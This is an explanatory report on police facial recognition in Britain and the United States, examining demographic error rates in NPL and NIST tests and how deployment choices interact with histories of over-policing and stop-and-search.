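# Police facial recognition and discrimination where there is a history of over-policing

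## What is police facial recognition, and why does the history of policing matter to it?

Police facial recognition uses software to compare an image of a face with stored photographs, so that officers can find someone they are looking for or identify someone they do not know. British forces began trying it on the street in the mid-2010s and now use it routinely. Critics at first worried mostly about mistakes, and about whether the software made more of them with darker-skinned and female faces. Another objection is that police could use the software unequally even if it recognises everyone equally well. They supply the photographs, choose which streets to scan and decide whom to question, and forces in Britain and the United States have for decades stopped, arrested and watched some groups more than others.

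### From a face to a match

According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), facial recognition software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a list of numbers called a template, and compares that template with stored ones, giving each pair a similarity score.

The numbers in a template do not correspond to anything a person would measure, such as the distance between the eyes. Engineers train a neural network on very large collections of photographs until it produces similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. A template usually runs to a few hundred numbers, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space of a few hundred dimensions. A common way to score two templates, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

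similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of arrow *a*. Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. Vendors often rescale the result, so officers can't compare scores from different products.

The police then need a face-match threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. According to POST, some British live systems use 0.6. If a passer-by scores 0.71 against one wanted man's photograph and 0.55 against another's, the system reports only the first as a possible match. Scores are on the vendor's own scale, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two faces belong to one person. The threshold's effect depends on how many photographs the system searches, because every extra photograph gives a stranger another chance of scoring above it.

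Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones, so testers report two figures together. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database or on the list that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not there that still return a match. The size of an error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, had 2,077 live alerts at the 0.6 setting, of which ten were wrong. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, which implies about 3.3 million scanned faces and describes the risk to somebody walking past. About one in 200 alerts was wrong, which is the relevant figure for how far an officer can rely on an alert.

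### Three uses

In live facial recognition, officers set up cameras in a public place, often on a van, and the system compares every face with a watchlist as people pass. The watchlist is the set of faces the police are looking for. For example, the British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports that Suffolk Police used it to find and arrest four people who had failed to appear in court, and a fifth for theft. Nearly everyone scanned is of no interest to the police, and the system deletes their data immediately. The force destroys the watchlist after each operation.

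Police use retrospective facial recognition after an event to search for a face from a still image. When a man attacked a bus driver with a knife in Tower Hamlets, in east London, officers searched for his face this way and quickly arrested a 20-year-old, who later received a prison sentence of more than five years. The image that officers submit is called the probe image, and the stored faces are the reference database. Most British searches use the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records. The system lists the most similar faces, a trained operator compares them by eye, and an investigating officer reviews any match that the operator confirms. Each search compares one suspect, or someone police take for a suspect, with everyone in the database, which consists largely of people whom police photographed on arrest and can include people who were never convicted.

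In officer-initiated facial recognition (British official documents call it "operator-initiated"), an officer uses a phone app to photograph a chosen person and check their face on the spot, without an arrest. In one case, South Wales Police stopped a 15-year-old they believed was missing. He would not give his name, so they identified him with the app and took him to safety. Because the officer scans only one person, the choice of whom to scan is critical. South Wales and Gwent have used the app for some time, and the Met has begun a pilot. StopWatch UK (2026), which campaigns on stop and search, criticised the Met in its newsletter *November 2026* for going ahead before Parliament had legislated.

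Police forces in England and Wales ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to POST, and the government put searches of the national database alone at more than 25,000 a month in late 2025. Live scanning covers far more faces, with 4.6 million scanned in 2024 by POST's count. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) summarises a count over a longer period by the consultancy Leapwise Advisory, which recorded 613 live deployments and 13.3 million faces scanned between 2015 and late September 2025, 10.3 million of them in 2024 and 2025. Officers took enforcement action after an alert 2,655 times, about once for every 5,000 faces scanned. These figures count scans, so a commuter who passes the same van on four mornings is counted four times.

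Police use of live facial recognition is still spreading. Thirteen of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales had used it by November 2025, and in January 2026 the Home Office, the interior ministry, announced 40 more vans to extend it to all 43. The Met installed the first permanent cameras in South London in October 2025, and in June 2026 Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported plans for the West End and Soho.

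### Stops, searches and surveillance

Stop and search lets British police search a person in the street without a warrant, usually on reasonable suspicion. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025) records 528,582 searches in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, of which 14.9% led to an arrest. In the year to March 2023, there were 24.5 searches for every 1,000 Black people and 5.9 for every 1,000 white people, according to government figures. StopWatch puts the London ratio at 3.6 to one in the year to March 2025. The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, reported that about one in four young Black men in London had been stopped and searched, and that the disparity was still at the level the Macpherson inquiry described in 1999. That inquiry examined the failed police investigation into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager killed by white youths in 1993, and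 found the Metropolitan Police institutionally racist.

New York provides the best-documented American case. Between January 2004 and June 2012, the city's police made about 4.4 million stops under a practice known as stop-and-frisk. Black and Hispanic people made up 83% of those stopped but just over half of the city's population. About 88% of stops ended with neither an arrest nor a summons. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), federal judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that the city had violated the constitutional bans on unreasonable searches and on unequal treatment by race. Recorded stops fell from a peak of about 686,000 in 2011 to below 12,000 by 2017, and the surge in crime that city officials had warned of did not happen.

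Police have also watched some communities without stopping anybody. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme, COINTELPRO, to monitor and disrupt political groups, with Black organisations among its main targets, and it separately wiretapped Martin Luther King. In Britain an undercover Met unit, the Special Demonstration Squad, gathered information on justice campaigns, including the Lawrence family's. After the September 2001 attacks, the New York police's "Demographics Unit" catalogued mosques, cafés and Muslim student groups. A senior commander testified in 2012 that the unit's work had produced no leads during his six years in charge.

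The closest precedent for facial recognition comes from Birmingham. In 2010 residents of two largely Muslim districts discovered that police had surrounded their neighbourhoods with about 200 cameras, some of them hidden and most of them for reading number plates. Counter-terrorism money had paid for the scheme, Project Champion, but the public had been told it was for general crime prevention. The cameras were removed after protests. Residents objected to where the police had put the cameras, and did not have to show that they misread Muslim drivers' number plates more often than other people's.

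### The Met's reviews

The Met uses facial recognition more than any other police force in Britain, so its record matters here. After a serving officer murdered Sarah Everard in 2021, the force asked Louise Casey, a member of the House of Lords, to examine its culture. Her 2023 review found the force institutionally racist, misogynistic and homophobic. In November 2025, a report by Shereen Daniels found that the way the institution is designed harms Black people, according to the BBC article *Anti-black discrimination systemic in Met*.

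Gillian Fairfield spent 11 months checking progress on Casey's 14 recommendations and published her findings in November 2026. Boad reports in *Metropolitan Police still institutionally racist, misogynist and homophobic three years on* that Fairfield found good progress on none of them, some progress on nine and limited progress on five. Fairfield credited the Met with stronger vetting and better outcomes in rape investigations, but wrote that the force still struggled to see racism as a structural problem. The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, pointed to higher standards and lower violence, and conceded that trust among Black Londoners still lagged. In spiked's *The Metropolitan Police are institutionally woke* (2026), Paul Birch rejected the verdict as contrary to observable reality.

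Part of the disagreement is over the term "institutional racism". Macpherson used it for a collective failure to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin, which can happen even if most officers are not deliberately racist. In 2023 Rowley accepted Casey's evidence but declined to use the term, calling it ambiguous and politicised. The reviews are relevant to how far Londoners can rely on the force to notice if a camera deployment discriminates, but they do not establish whether any given deployment does.

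### What an arrest record measures

An arrest requires an officer to be present and to suspect criminal conduct. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 people, and 5% of each group carry cannabis on any given day. If police search 100 people from A and 350 from B at random, they will find about five carriers in A and about 17 in B. The records will then show more than three times as many offenders in B, even though the same share of each group carries cannabis.

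Police do not search people at random, and their choices affect who ends up in police records. Of the 754,046 arrests in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, 78,746, or about one in ten, resulted from a stop and search. According to StopWatch UK, Met officers search for drugs four times as often as for weapons. Drug possession is the standard example of an offence that enters the records mainly when police look for it.

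Records of other offences depend much less on police choices. Police usually record a robbery because the victim reports it, and very few killings go unrecorded. Differences between groups in arrests for such crimes can reflect real differences in offending, which may in turn be related to poverty, age and neighbourhood. Over-policing here means police attention beyond what a group's share of offending, or its need for protection, would explain. Showing that a group is over-policed requires an estimate of the share of police attention it would be expected to receive, and experts disagree about that estimate.

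The simplest way to measure racial disparity in police searches is to compare search rates per resident, but this can mislead. StopWatch cites research by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime and King's College London on the 24 London wards with the most acute disparities, where a Black Londoner could be up to 48 times more likely to be searched than a white one. A ward with few Black residents and many Black visitors would have a very high ratio even if officers treated everyone on the street alike, because visitors are included in the search figures but not in the resident population.

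Some criminologists therefore prefer to compare stops with the "available" population, the people who are out in public where and when police make stops. Waddington, Stenson and Don (2004) used this measure in Reading and Slough and found that stops roughly matched it. Critics reply that availability is not neutral, because people without work or private space spend more time on the street, and police choose which streets to patrol.

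The City of New York argued in *Floyd* for a third benchmark, the racial make-up of crime suspects. Scheindlin rejected it because nearly nine in ten of the people stopped had apparently done nothing wrong, and she saw no reason to assume that innocent people share the racial profile of suspects. Her reasoning is persuasive when most of the people stopped appear to be innocent, but it would carry less weight for arrests based on strong evidence.

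Another test compares how often stops find something, which avoids having to choose a population to compare stops against. In New York, officers found weapons in 1.0% of stops of Black people and 1.4% of stops of white people, which suggests that they stopped Black people on weaker grounds. The test is imperfect because an average mixes obvious cases with marginal ones, and bias would mainly affect the marginal ones. For live facial recognition, the crowd that walked past the cameras is another possible comparison population.

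### Discrimination and disproportionality

Disproportionality means that a group's share of stops, arrests or scans exceeds its share of a stated comparison population. The term does not identify a cause, which makes it useful to statisticians and convenient for institutions. StopWatch UK quotes Fairfield's account of three briefings by senior Met officers at which "no senior leader had used the word racism", and when her team asked, officers and staff spoke of disproportionality.

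The Equality Act 2010, which covers Britain, distinguishes two main forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or religion. An officer who photographs a man because he is Black discriminates directly, whatever the facial recognition app then shows. Indirect discrimination arises from a rule or practice that applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies it can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A watchlist of everyone wanted for a certain drug offence might be indirectly discriminatory if past searches had concentrated on one group. Catching offenders is plainly a legitimate aim, so the force would have to show that the list was a proportionate way to do it.

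American lawyers call the second idea disparate impact. It applies more narrowly in the United States, because since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) a claim of racial discrimination under the Constitution has required proof of a discriminatory purpose, not just unequal effects. Under the Public Sector Equality Duty, British public bodies must also consider how their actions affect protected groups, both before and while they act.

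### Designing with discrimination in view

A police force that wants to avoid repeating this history has to consider both the algorithm and the watchlist. Government-commissioned testing found that the algorithm used for national database searches was, in some circumstances, more likely to wrongly return faces from certain demographic groups. Forces also choose whose faces to put on a watchlist. National guidance allows them to include wanted people, suspects, missing or vulnerable people and people who pose a risk. A list of 50 people wanted for rape will draw on past policing quite differently from a list of thousands wanted for anything.

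The government says the new vans will go to high-crime areas. That label may be a fair guide to need when it is based on victims' reports, but when it is based on drug arrests, it partly reflects where officers were already searching.

How an officer responds to an alert is a separate decision. Of the 2,067 correct alerts in the Met's 2024–25 figures, 962 led to an arrest. The rest, more than half, led to a conversation, a check on court-imposed conditions or no action. These encounters take place in a country where police use force on Black people about 3.5 times as often as on white people, according to StopWatch's reading of Home Office data.

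Finally, someone needs the power to stop a deployment when its results look wrong, and needs to see those results in time to act. In Britain, a force's own officers ordinarily authorise each live operation. The government describes outside oversight as fragmented, with responsibility divided among the courts, an information regulator, an equality commission, a police inspectorate, a complaints body and a camera commissioner.

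## Does facial recognition make more mistakes for some groups than for others?

Some facial recognition systems make more mistakes with some groups than with others. The size of the gap depends on the algorithm, the match threshold and the photographs, and the best recent algorithms have much smaller gaps than older ones. A false match may lead officers to stop or investigate an innocent person, while a miss lets a wanted person walk past. The group with the most false matches does not always have the most misses.

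### Why one threshold produces unequal errors

Scores between strangers vary, and only the few highest cause false matches. If a network gives strangers in one group slightly more similar templates than strangers in another, that group's scores are all a little higher, and far more of them cross the threshold.

A small rise in the average score between strangers can make false matches more than ten times as common, as an invented example shows. Suppose that scores between strangers in group A form a bell curve with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that scores in group B have the same spread around an average of 0.25. With the threshold at 0.70, two strangers from A must score five standard deviations above average to match, which happens about three times in ten million comparisons. Two strangers from B must score 4.5 standard deviations above average, which happens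 about 34 times in ten million. A search against 10,000 photographs of people from the same group would then return a stranger about 0.3% of the time in A and 3.3% of the time in B.

The usual explanation for the higher scores is the training data. Training makes the templates of different people more distinct, so if the data includes few Black women, the network learns less about how to tell them apart. Sex, age and ethnicity also matter regardless of the training data, because two women of the same age and ethnicity share more features than two people picked at random. Most false matches therefore pair people from the same group, and if a database has many photographs of one group, people in that group have more near-lookalikes there.

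Misses have partly different causes from false matches. Bad lighting, sunglasses, a turned head or an old reference photograph all lower the similarity score between two pictures of the same person. Cameras set for lighter skin can underexpose darker faces and lose detail, which lowers the score further.

### *Gender Shades* and the American tests

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) brought the issue to public attention. They tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software got the sex wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

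Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well software guessed whether a face was male or female. They did not test matching, so their percentages are not rates at which police software confuses one person with another. But they showed that companies were selling face software without checking how it performed on darker-skinned women. Essex Police's review of its live system, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), cites the study among findings on ethnic bias in facial recognition without mentioning that it tested gender classification.

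In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, where the software decides whether two pictures show the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. When they searched American police photographs for one face among many, African American women had the highest rates of false matches. Rates of missed matches varied much less between groups. Many algorithms developed in China did not have raised false match rates for East Asian faces, which supports the explanation that the gaps come from training data. A few algorithms, including ones from NEC and Idemia, showed no detectable gap in false matches when searching a database.

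Vendors have since replaced most of the software in that study, and NIST now tests new algorithms as companies submit them. Its demographic tables group good-quality photographs by sex, age band and region of birth. False match rates are still typically highest for older women born in West Africa and lowest for younger men born in eastern Europe, and for many algorithms the highest rate is at least ten times the lowest. Overall rates are far lower than in 2019.

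Jennings relies on a NIST result from July 2022 for Corsight, the Israeli company whose algorithm Essex uses. At a threshold that gave white men one false match in 1,000 comparisons, the rate per 1,000 was 0.7 for Black men, 0.5 for white women and 1.1 for Black women. Corsight subtracted the lowest rate from the highest to get 0.0006, which it called the smallest "bias differential" of any algorithm tested. That difference is small because the rates themselves are small, but Black women's false match rate was still about twice that of white women. Computer Weekly reported criticism that the testing claims were misleading. The rates also come from one-to-one comparisons, whereas a live system compares each passing face with hundreds or thousands of others.

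### Britain's national search algorithm

The most detailed evidence on British retrospective searches comes from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. The Home Office commissioned NPL to test Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, the software then used to search the Police National Database.

NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. Most came from acting and extras agencies, and the rest were teenage police cadets. NPL added one custody-style picture of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 "filler" images, which were real custody photographs from the Met. The fillers contained roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. NPL then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture it had left out.

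With no threshold, Cognitec ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person is not in the database, so NPL repeated the analysis at several thresholds to see how the software handles people who are absent. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Group of the person searched for | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.85 | True positives at 0.85 | True positives at 0.9 |
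|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7 | 0.2 | 97.4 | 91.9 |
| Asian | 4.0 | 0.2 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Black | 5.5 | 0.6 | 96.8 | 86.9 |
| White | 0.04 | 0.0 | 96.9 | 91.3 |
| Asian women | 3.0 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Asian men | 5.3 | 0.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Black women | 9.9 | 1.2 | 98.0 | 90.1 |
| Black men | 0.4 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 83.0 |
| White women | 0.1 | 0.0 | 96.8 | 92.1 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 90.5 |

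Lower numbers are better in the false positive columns, and higher numbers are better in the true positive columns. The 9.9 in the row for Black women means that, when police search at 0.8 for a Black woman who is not in the database, about one search in ten returns a photograph of somebody else. The rows describe the person in the probe image, but a false match in a retrospective search mainly affects the stranger whose custody photograph comes up, because police may treat them as a suspect. The stranger usually but not always belongs to the same group as the person in the probe image.

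At a threshold of 0.8, the software found between 98.6% and 99.6% of the people who were in the database in each of the six groups, so the inequality was in the false positives. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but Cognitec missed 17% of Black men and 9.5% of white men. A threshold of 0.85 came closest to equality on both measures, although Black women still had the most false positives and Black men the most misses. Police chiefs raised the threshold for national searches, then reversed the change when forces complained of fewer leads.

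The false positive rate also varied by age: at a threshold of 0.8, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

The ratio between the Black and white rates at a threshold of 0.8, roughly 140 to 1, is much less certain than it looks. The white rate seems to come from a single volunteer, since its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved it) is as large as the rate itself. The gap is still real, because even allowing for chance, the plausible range for Black subjects starts at about 2.6%, far above the white rate.

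Police searches differ from the test in two ways that probably increase errors. The volunteers' pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and most CCTV stills are much worse. The national database is also about 90 times the size of the test database. However, NPL did not include the trained operators who check results and may reject some false matches. NPL also found that the mix of people police search for can skew the results more than the algorithm does.

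The police inspectorate reported in November 2026 on how forces use the system. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post summarising the Guardian's coverage, inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found users submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

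### NEC, Idemia and Corsight

NPL has tested three other algorithms on the same volunteers, so the comparison is fairer than most, but each vendor uses its own scale for thresholds.

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police use. In searches of still photographs, the software ranked the right person first every time. For the live test, volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, and NPL later ran the video against its own watchlists. At the default threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000, it would give a false alert for about one in 6,000 passers-by not on it.

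At that setting NEC recognised 83% of Black women and 90% of everyone else. It also missed more people under 21, though Mansfield thought crowding explained part of this. Most of the cadets came on the busiest day, when the system recognised 77% of people shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, presumably because other pedestrians hid the shorter people from the camera. False matches became clearly unequal when Mansfield lowered the threshold. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 people the software wrongly matched were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. Mansfield advised forces to use 0.6 or above.

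Idemia's algorithm, which the Home Office has chosen for its new matching service, had the best result. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every pair of photographs of the same person scored at least 3,981 and no pair of different people scored above 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group. Differences between groups appeared only at thresholds outside that range. At a setting where 2.0% of searches for people not in the database returned a false match, the rate was 2.4% for Black and Asian subjects and 1.5% for white subjects. Cognitec's algorithm, at a similar overall rate of 2.7%, had rates of 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects.

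This is good evidence that large gaps between groups are avoidable, but Idemia may still make mistakes in use. NPL notes that scores shift with image quality, so a poor CCTV image might score below 3,051 against the right person's photograph.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same replayed street video to test Corsight's algorithm, which Essex uses for live scanning. At Essex's threshold of 55, the true positive rate was 89%, with the highest rate for Black men (94%) and the lowest for white men (86%). With all 180,000 fillers on the watchlist, there were seven false alerts, involving two Black volunteers and one Asian volunteer. Lowering the threshold to 50 raised the number of false alerts to 21. The false alert rate was then 1.71% for Black subjects, 0.20% for Asian subjects and zero for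 white subjects, a difference that the laboratory judged statistically significant.

For shorter watchlists at the same threshold, NPL estimated one false alert for every 5,700 people with a list of 18,000 and one for every 57,000 with a list of 1,800. By February 2026, Essex had scanned 2,586,230 faces using lists that averaged about 2,000 people. At NPL's rate for the list of 1,800, it should have had about 45 false alerts, but Jennings reports four. Part of the reason may be that Essex is mostly white and no white volunteer set off a false alert at that threshold. A force also counts only the errors its officers discover.

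Before NPL had reported on Corsight, Essex Police said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep errors equal between groups. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, that number came from the test of NEC's software. Corsight's software scores matches on a different scale, so the same threshold may not keep its errors equal.

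### The street test in Essex

In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past police vans that were scanning the public in Chelmsford. Biometric Update reports that the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. NPL's figure for the same company's algorithm at the same threshold was 89%.

The test conditions differed in ways that probably matter. NPL asked its volunteers to walk through the cameras' field of view and not to look down at their phones. It filmed on bright summer days and used watchlist photographs taken on the day of the walk. The Cambridge team worked in winter, during a live police deployment, and aimed to reproduce real conditions. The two teams may also have tested different versions of the software. None of this fully explains a gap of 38 percentage points. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), from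 the independent panel that advises Essex public services on data, record a suggestion that the force bring the two teams together to find out why their results differed. Essex Police wrote in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), its public explanation of the tests, that both studies showed the algorithm performing at a high level, but did not give either recognition rate.

The Cambridge researchers also found that the system recognised men more often than women and Black participants more often than others. Jennings puts the difference at about ten more correct identifications per 100 Black people than per 100 white people. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, quote the criminologist Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, as saying that an offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be identified if they were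 Black. Essex Police suspended its deployments because of the finding and resumed them in April 2026.

This bias is the opposite of the one that *Gender Shades* made famous. The system missed Black people less often, so a wanted Black person was more likely to be arrested than a wanted white person walking down the same street. If two people wanted for the same offence face different odds of arrest because of their colour, enforcement is unequal, even if police are entitled to arrest both. In an area with a history of over-policing, this adds to the existing inequality. Wilding and Booth report that the developers may have overtrained the algorithm on Black faces and that experts think a change of settings could correct the bias.

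Accounts of the false matches conflict. Wilding and Booth quote the Cambridge report as noting that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample, and that this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Jennings, summarising the same study, writes that there was no disparity in incorrect identification. If the system misidentified participants at random, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Six cases are too few to measure the size of a disparity, but they do not support Jennings's claim that there was none.

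### What "no significant difference" means

NPL calls a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. It treats a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A system can meet this standard because there are no real differences between groups, or because the test was too small to detect them.

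NEC's system recognised Black women seven percentage points less often than everyone else. Chance alone would produce a gap that large 5.1% of the time. Because this was above the 5% threshold for significance, Mansfield reported no significant difference and counted the system as equitable on this measure. Nearly identical evidence, with a figure of 4.9%, would have led to the opposite verdict.

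The tests include thousands of searches but only about 400 people, and the number of people matters more because software that confuses someone with a stranger once will often do so again. NPL's averages for Corsight imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts at 55. With two or three people behind all the errors, no statistical test could show whether the groups differ.

The same limit applies to misses. The standard errors in the Corsight test imply that NPL had about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the system's true recognition rates for two ethnic groups differed by six percentage points, and about a 30% chance if they differed by three. A system with a three-point gap could therefore easily pass.

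The choice of comparison also matters for Corsight's recognition rates, which were 94% for Black men and 86% for white men. NPL tested all six ethnicity and sex groups together and found no significant variation. Comparing only those two groups gives a gap about three times its standard error, which would normally be significant. That comparison is partly unfair because it picks the highest and lowest groups after the results are known. More Black volunteers also attended on 28 July, when recognition was best overall, which may have widened the gap. Still, Cambridge tested different people on a different street and found a significant difference in the same direction, so the effect is probably real.

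A result of zero errors needs the same caution. Cognitec produced no false positives at 0.9 for any of the 111 Black volunteers, but that is compatible with up to about 2.7% of Black people being prone to a false match against a database of that size. This figure comes from a standard rule of thumb that when an event has not happened in *n* independent cases, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*.

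NPL's false positive results look more convincing together than separately. At the settings where errors were common enough to count, Black volunteers had the highest rate with Cognitec, NEC and Corsight, and tied with Asian volunteers for the highest with Idemia. At NEC's recommended threshold of 0.6, where Mansfield found no significant imbalance, the software wrongly matched seven people, four of them Asian and three Black. White volunteers accounted for 45% of the walks, so the probability that none of the seven would be white by chance alone is about 1.5%. The tests used the same volunteers, so they are not fully independent, but the Cambridge sample points the same way.

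A better standard would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require a test big enough to show that the true gap is smaller. A system could then no longer pass because its test was too small to detect a gap. In the Corsight report, NPL partly met this standard by using a limit from national police guidance, which suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people. At a threshold of 50 with a list of 18,000, the estimated rate for Black women was about one in 375, so the system failed. With a list of 1,800 it passed, at about one in 3,700, even though Black women had the highest rate of any group.

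Live results cannot settle the matter quickly either. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that 353,000 faces had been scanned since April without a false match. By the same rule of thumb, the true false-match rate is probably below about one in 118,000. Because there were no reported errors to compare, the figure does not show whether Black and white passers-by face the same risk.

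## Would an equally accurate system still fall harder on some groups?

Software with identical error rates for every group can still produce more alerts and arrests in one group than in another, because police decide whose faces it scans and whose photographs it compares them with. That inequality would remain even with an algorithm as accurate for all groups as Idemia's was in the laboratory.

### How many alerts to expect

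In a live deployment, the number of alerts that police can expect within a group is:

expected alerts = people scanned × [share on the watchlist × true positive rate + share not on it × false positive rate]

The part before the plus sign gives correct alerts, and the part after it gives false ones. The software and its threshold largely determine the two rates. Police influence the number of people scanned when they choose a street, and the share of those people on the watchlist when they choose which names to put on it.

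Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, 90% from group A and 10% from group B. Police use a camera van to scan 10,000 people outside a station where 60% of passers-by are from A and 40% are from B. The false positive rate is 0.017% for both groups, or about one in 6,000, which is Mansfield's estimate for the Met's software with a watchlist of 10,000. Suppose also that 0.04% of the passers-by from A and 0.12% of those from B are on the watchlist, and that the system recognises 89% of the listed people in each group.

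| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| People scanned | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| False alerts expected | 1.02 | 0.68 |
| False alerts per 100,000 residents | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Correct alerts expected | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Correct alerts per 100,000 residents | 2.4 | 43 |

The van produces 1.7 false alerts, and the rate per resident is six times higher for B, entirely because of the choice of site. A better algorithm would reduce the number of false alerts but would not change this ratio. At the 0.0003% false positive rate that the Met reported for 2024–25, the van would produce 0.03 false alerts, and the rate per resident would still be six times higher for B.

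The risk of a false alert is still tiny when multiplied by six, so the correct alerts matter more. The Met had about 200 correct alerts for every false one. In the example, B has 18 times as many correct alerts per resident as A, because the site multiplies the rate by six and the watchlist multiplies it by three. A difference in recognition rates, such as the higher rate for Black people that the Cambridge researchers found in Chelmsford, would multiply the ratio again.

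A passer-by from B runs the same risk of a false alert as a passer-by from A walking beside them. The rate of false alerts per passer-by is the right measure of whether the software treats people alike, but the rate per resident better shows how the burden of a deployment falls on two communities. The rate per resident can still mislead if many of the people outside the station live elsewhere.

Whether the extra correct alerts are unfair depends on why a larger share of B is on the list. If more people in B have skipped bail on robbery charges, the list reflects offending that victims reported. If police found their offences by searching B more often, as in the earlier cannabis example, the alerts extend the effects of that unequal searching.

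### Where the cameras go

In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology, counted 443 deployments by the force between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 263 (59%) were in wards where the White share of residents is below the London average. In 2025 alone, the figure was 145 of 231 (63%). If about half of London's wards fall on each side of the average, the less white wards received about one and a half times as many deployments as the others, a much smaller imbalance than the one in the invented city.

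The evidence on Black residents is weaker. The London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year took place* (2025), a press release from Garbett, reports that 92 of the 180 deployments in 2024 (51%) were in areas with an above-average proportion of Black residents. The locations are approximate, according to the release, because the Met did not supply precise ones. Some individual sites are well above average. Black people make up 40% of residents in Thornton Heath, 36% in Northumberland Park and 34% around Deptford High Street, compared with 13.5% across London, the figure given in Computer Weekly's *Met Police to deploy permanent facial recognition tech in Croydon*. Computer Weekly presented the three neighbourhood figures as if they described whole boroughs.

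The spread between boroughs is much wider. By Garbett's count, Westminster has had 37 deployments for every 100,000 residents and Croydon 14, while Bromley, next door to Croydon, has had 0.9. Westminster's rate is a poor guide to how often its residents are scanned, because the West End draws crowds from everywhere. Lambeth, which has one of London's largest Black populations, has had only 2.5. Nobody knows what share of the people scanned were Black, because the system deletes a passer-by's data at once and does not record ethnicity.

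Hackney Citizen's *Zoë Garbett urges Met to ‘immediately stop’ use of ‘invasive’ facial recognition* reports the Met's explanation that it has used the cameras in all 32 boroughs and sends them where the threat from crime is greatest. Most deployments rely on the "hotspot" category in the force's policy. As Garbett quotes it, a hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Officers can identify a hotspot from crime data, intelligence or "operational experience as to future criminality", so they can use crime forecasts as well as reported crimes.

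This definition may explain some of the spread. Croydon and Bromley belong to the same command area, so a ranking by crime rate could put most of that area's hotspots in Croydon. But the definition still leaves officers a wide choice. London could be divided into nearly 10,000 squares 400 metres wide, and a quarter of those would be about 2,500 possible hotspots, many times the number of deployments in a year. The definition does not cover how officers choose among them.

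Garbett also says Met officers told her that arrests made at the cameras do not count towards an area's crime rate, although she was still waiting for written confirmation. If that is right, a deployment cannot directly raise the recorded crime rate of the area where it takes place.

New York's police mainly search still images, so exposure there depends on the cameras that supply the images. Volunteers for Amnesty International mapped cameras at street junctions, and in 2022 the organisation reported that neighbourhoods in the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens with a higher proportion of non-white residents had more of them, and that people in areas with more stop-and-frisk were more exposed. The map measures how easily police could obtain a picture of someone's face in each area, but not how often they ran a search.

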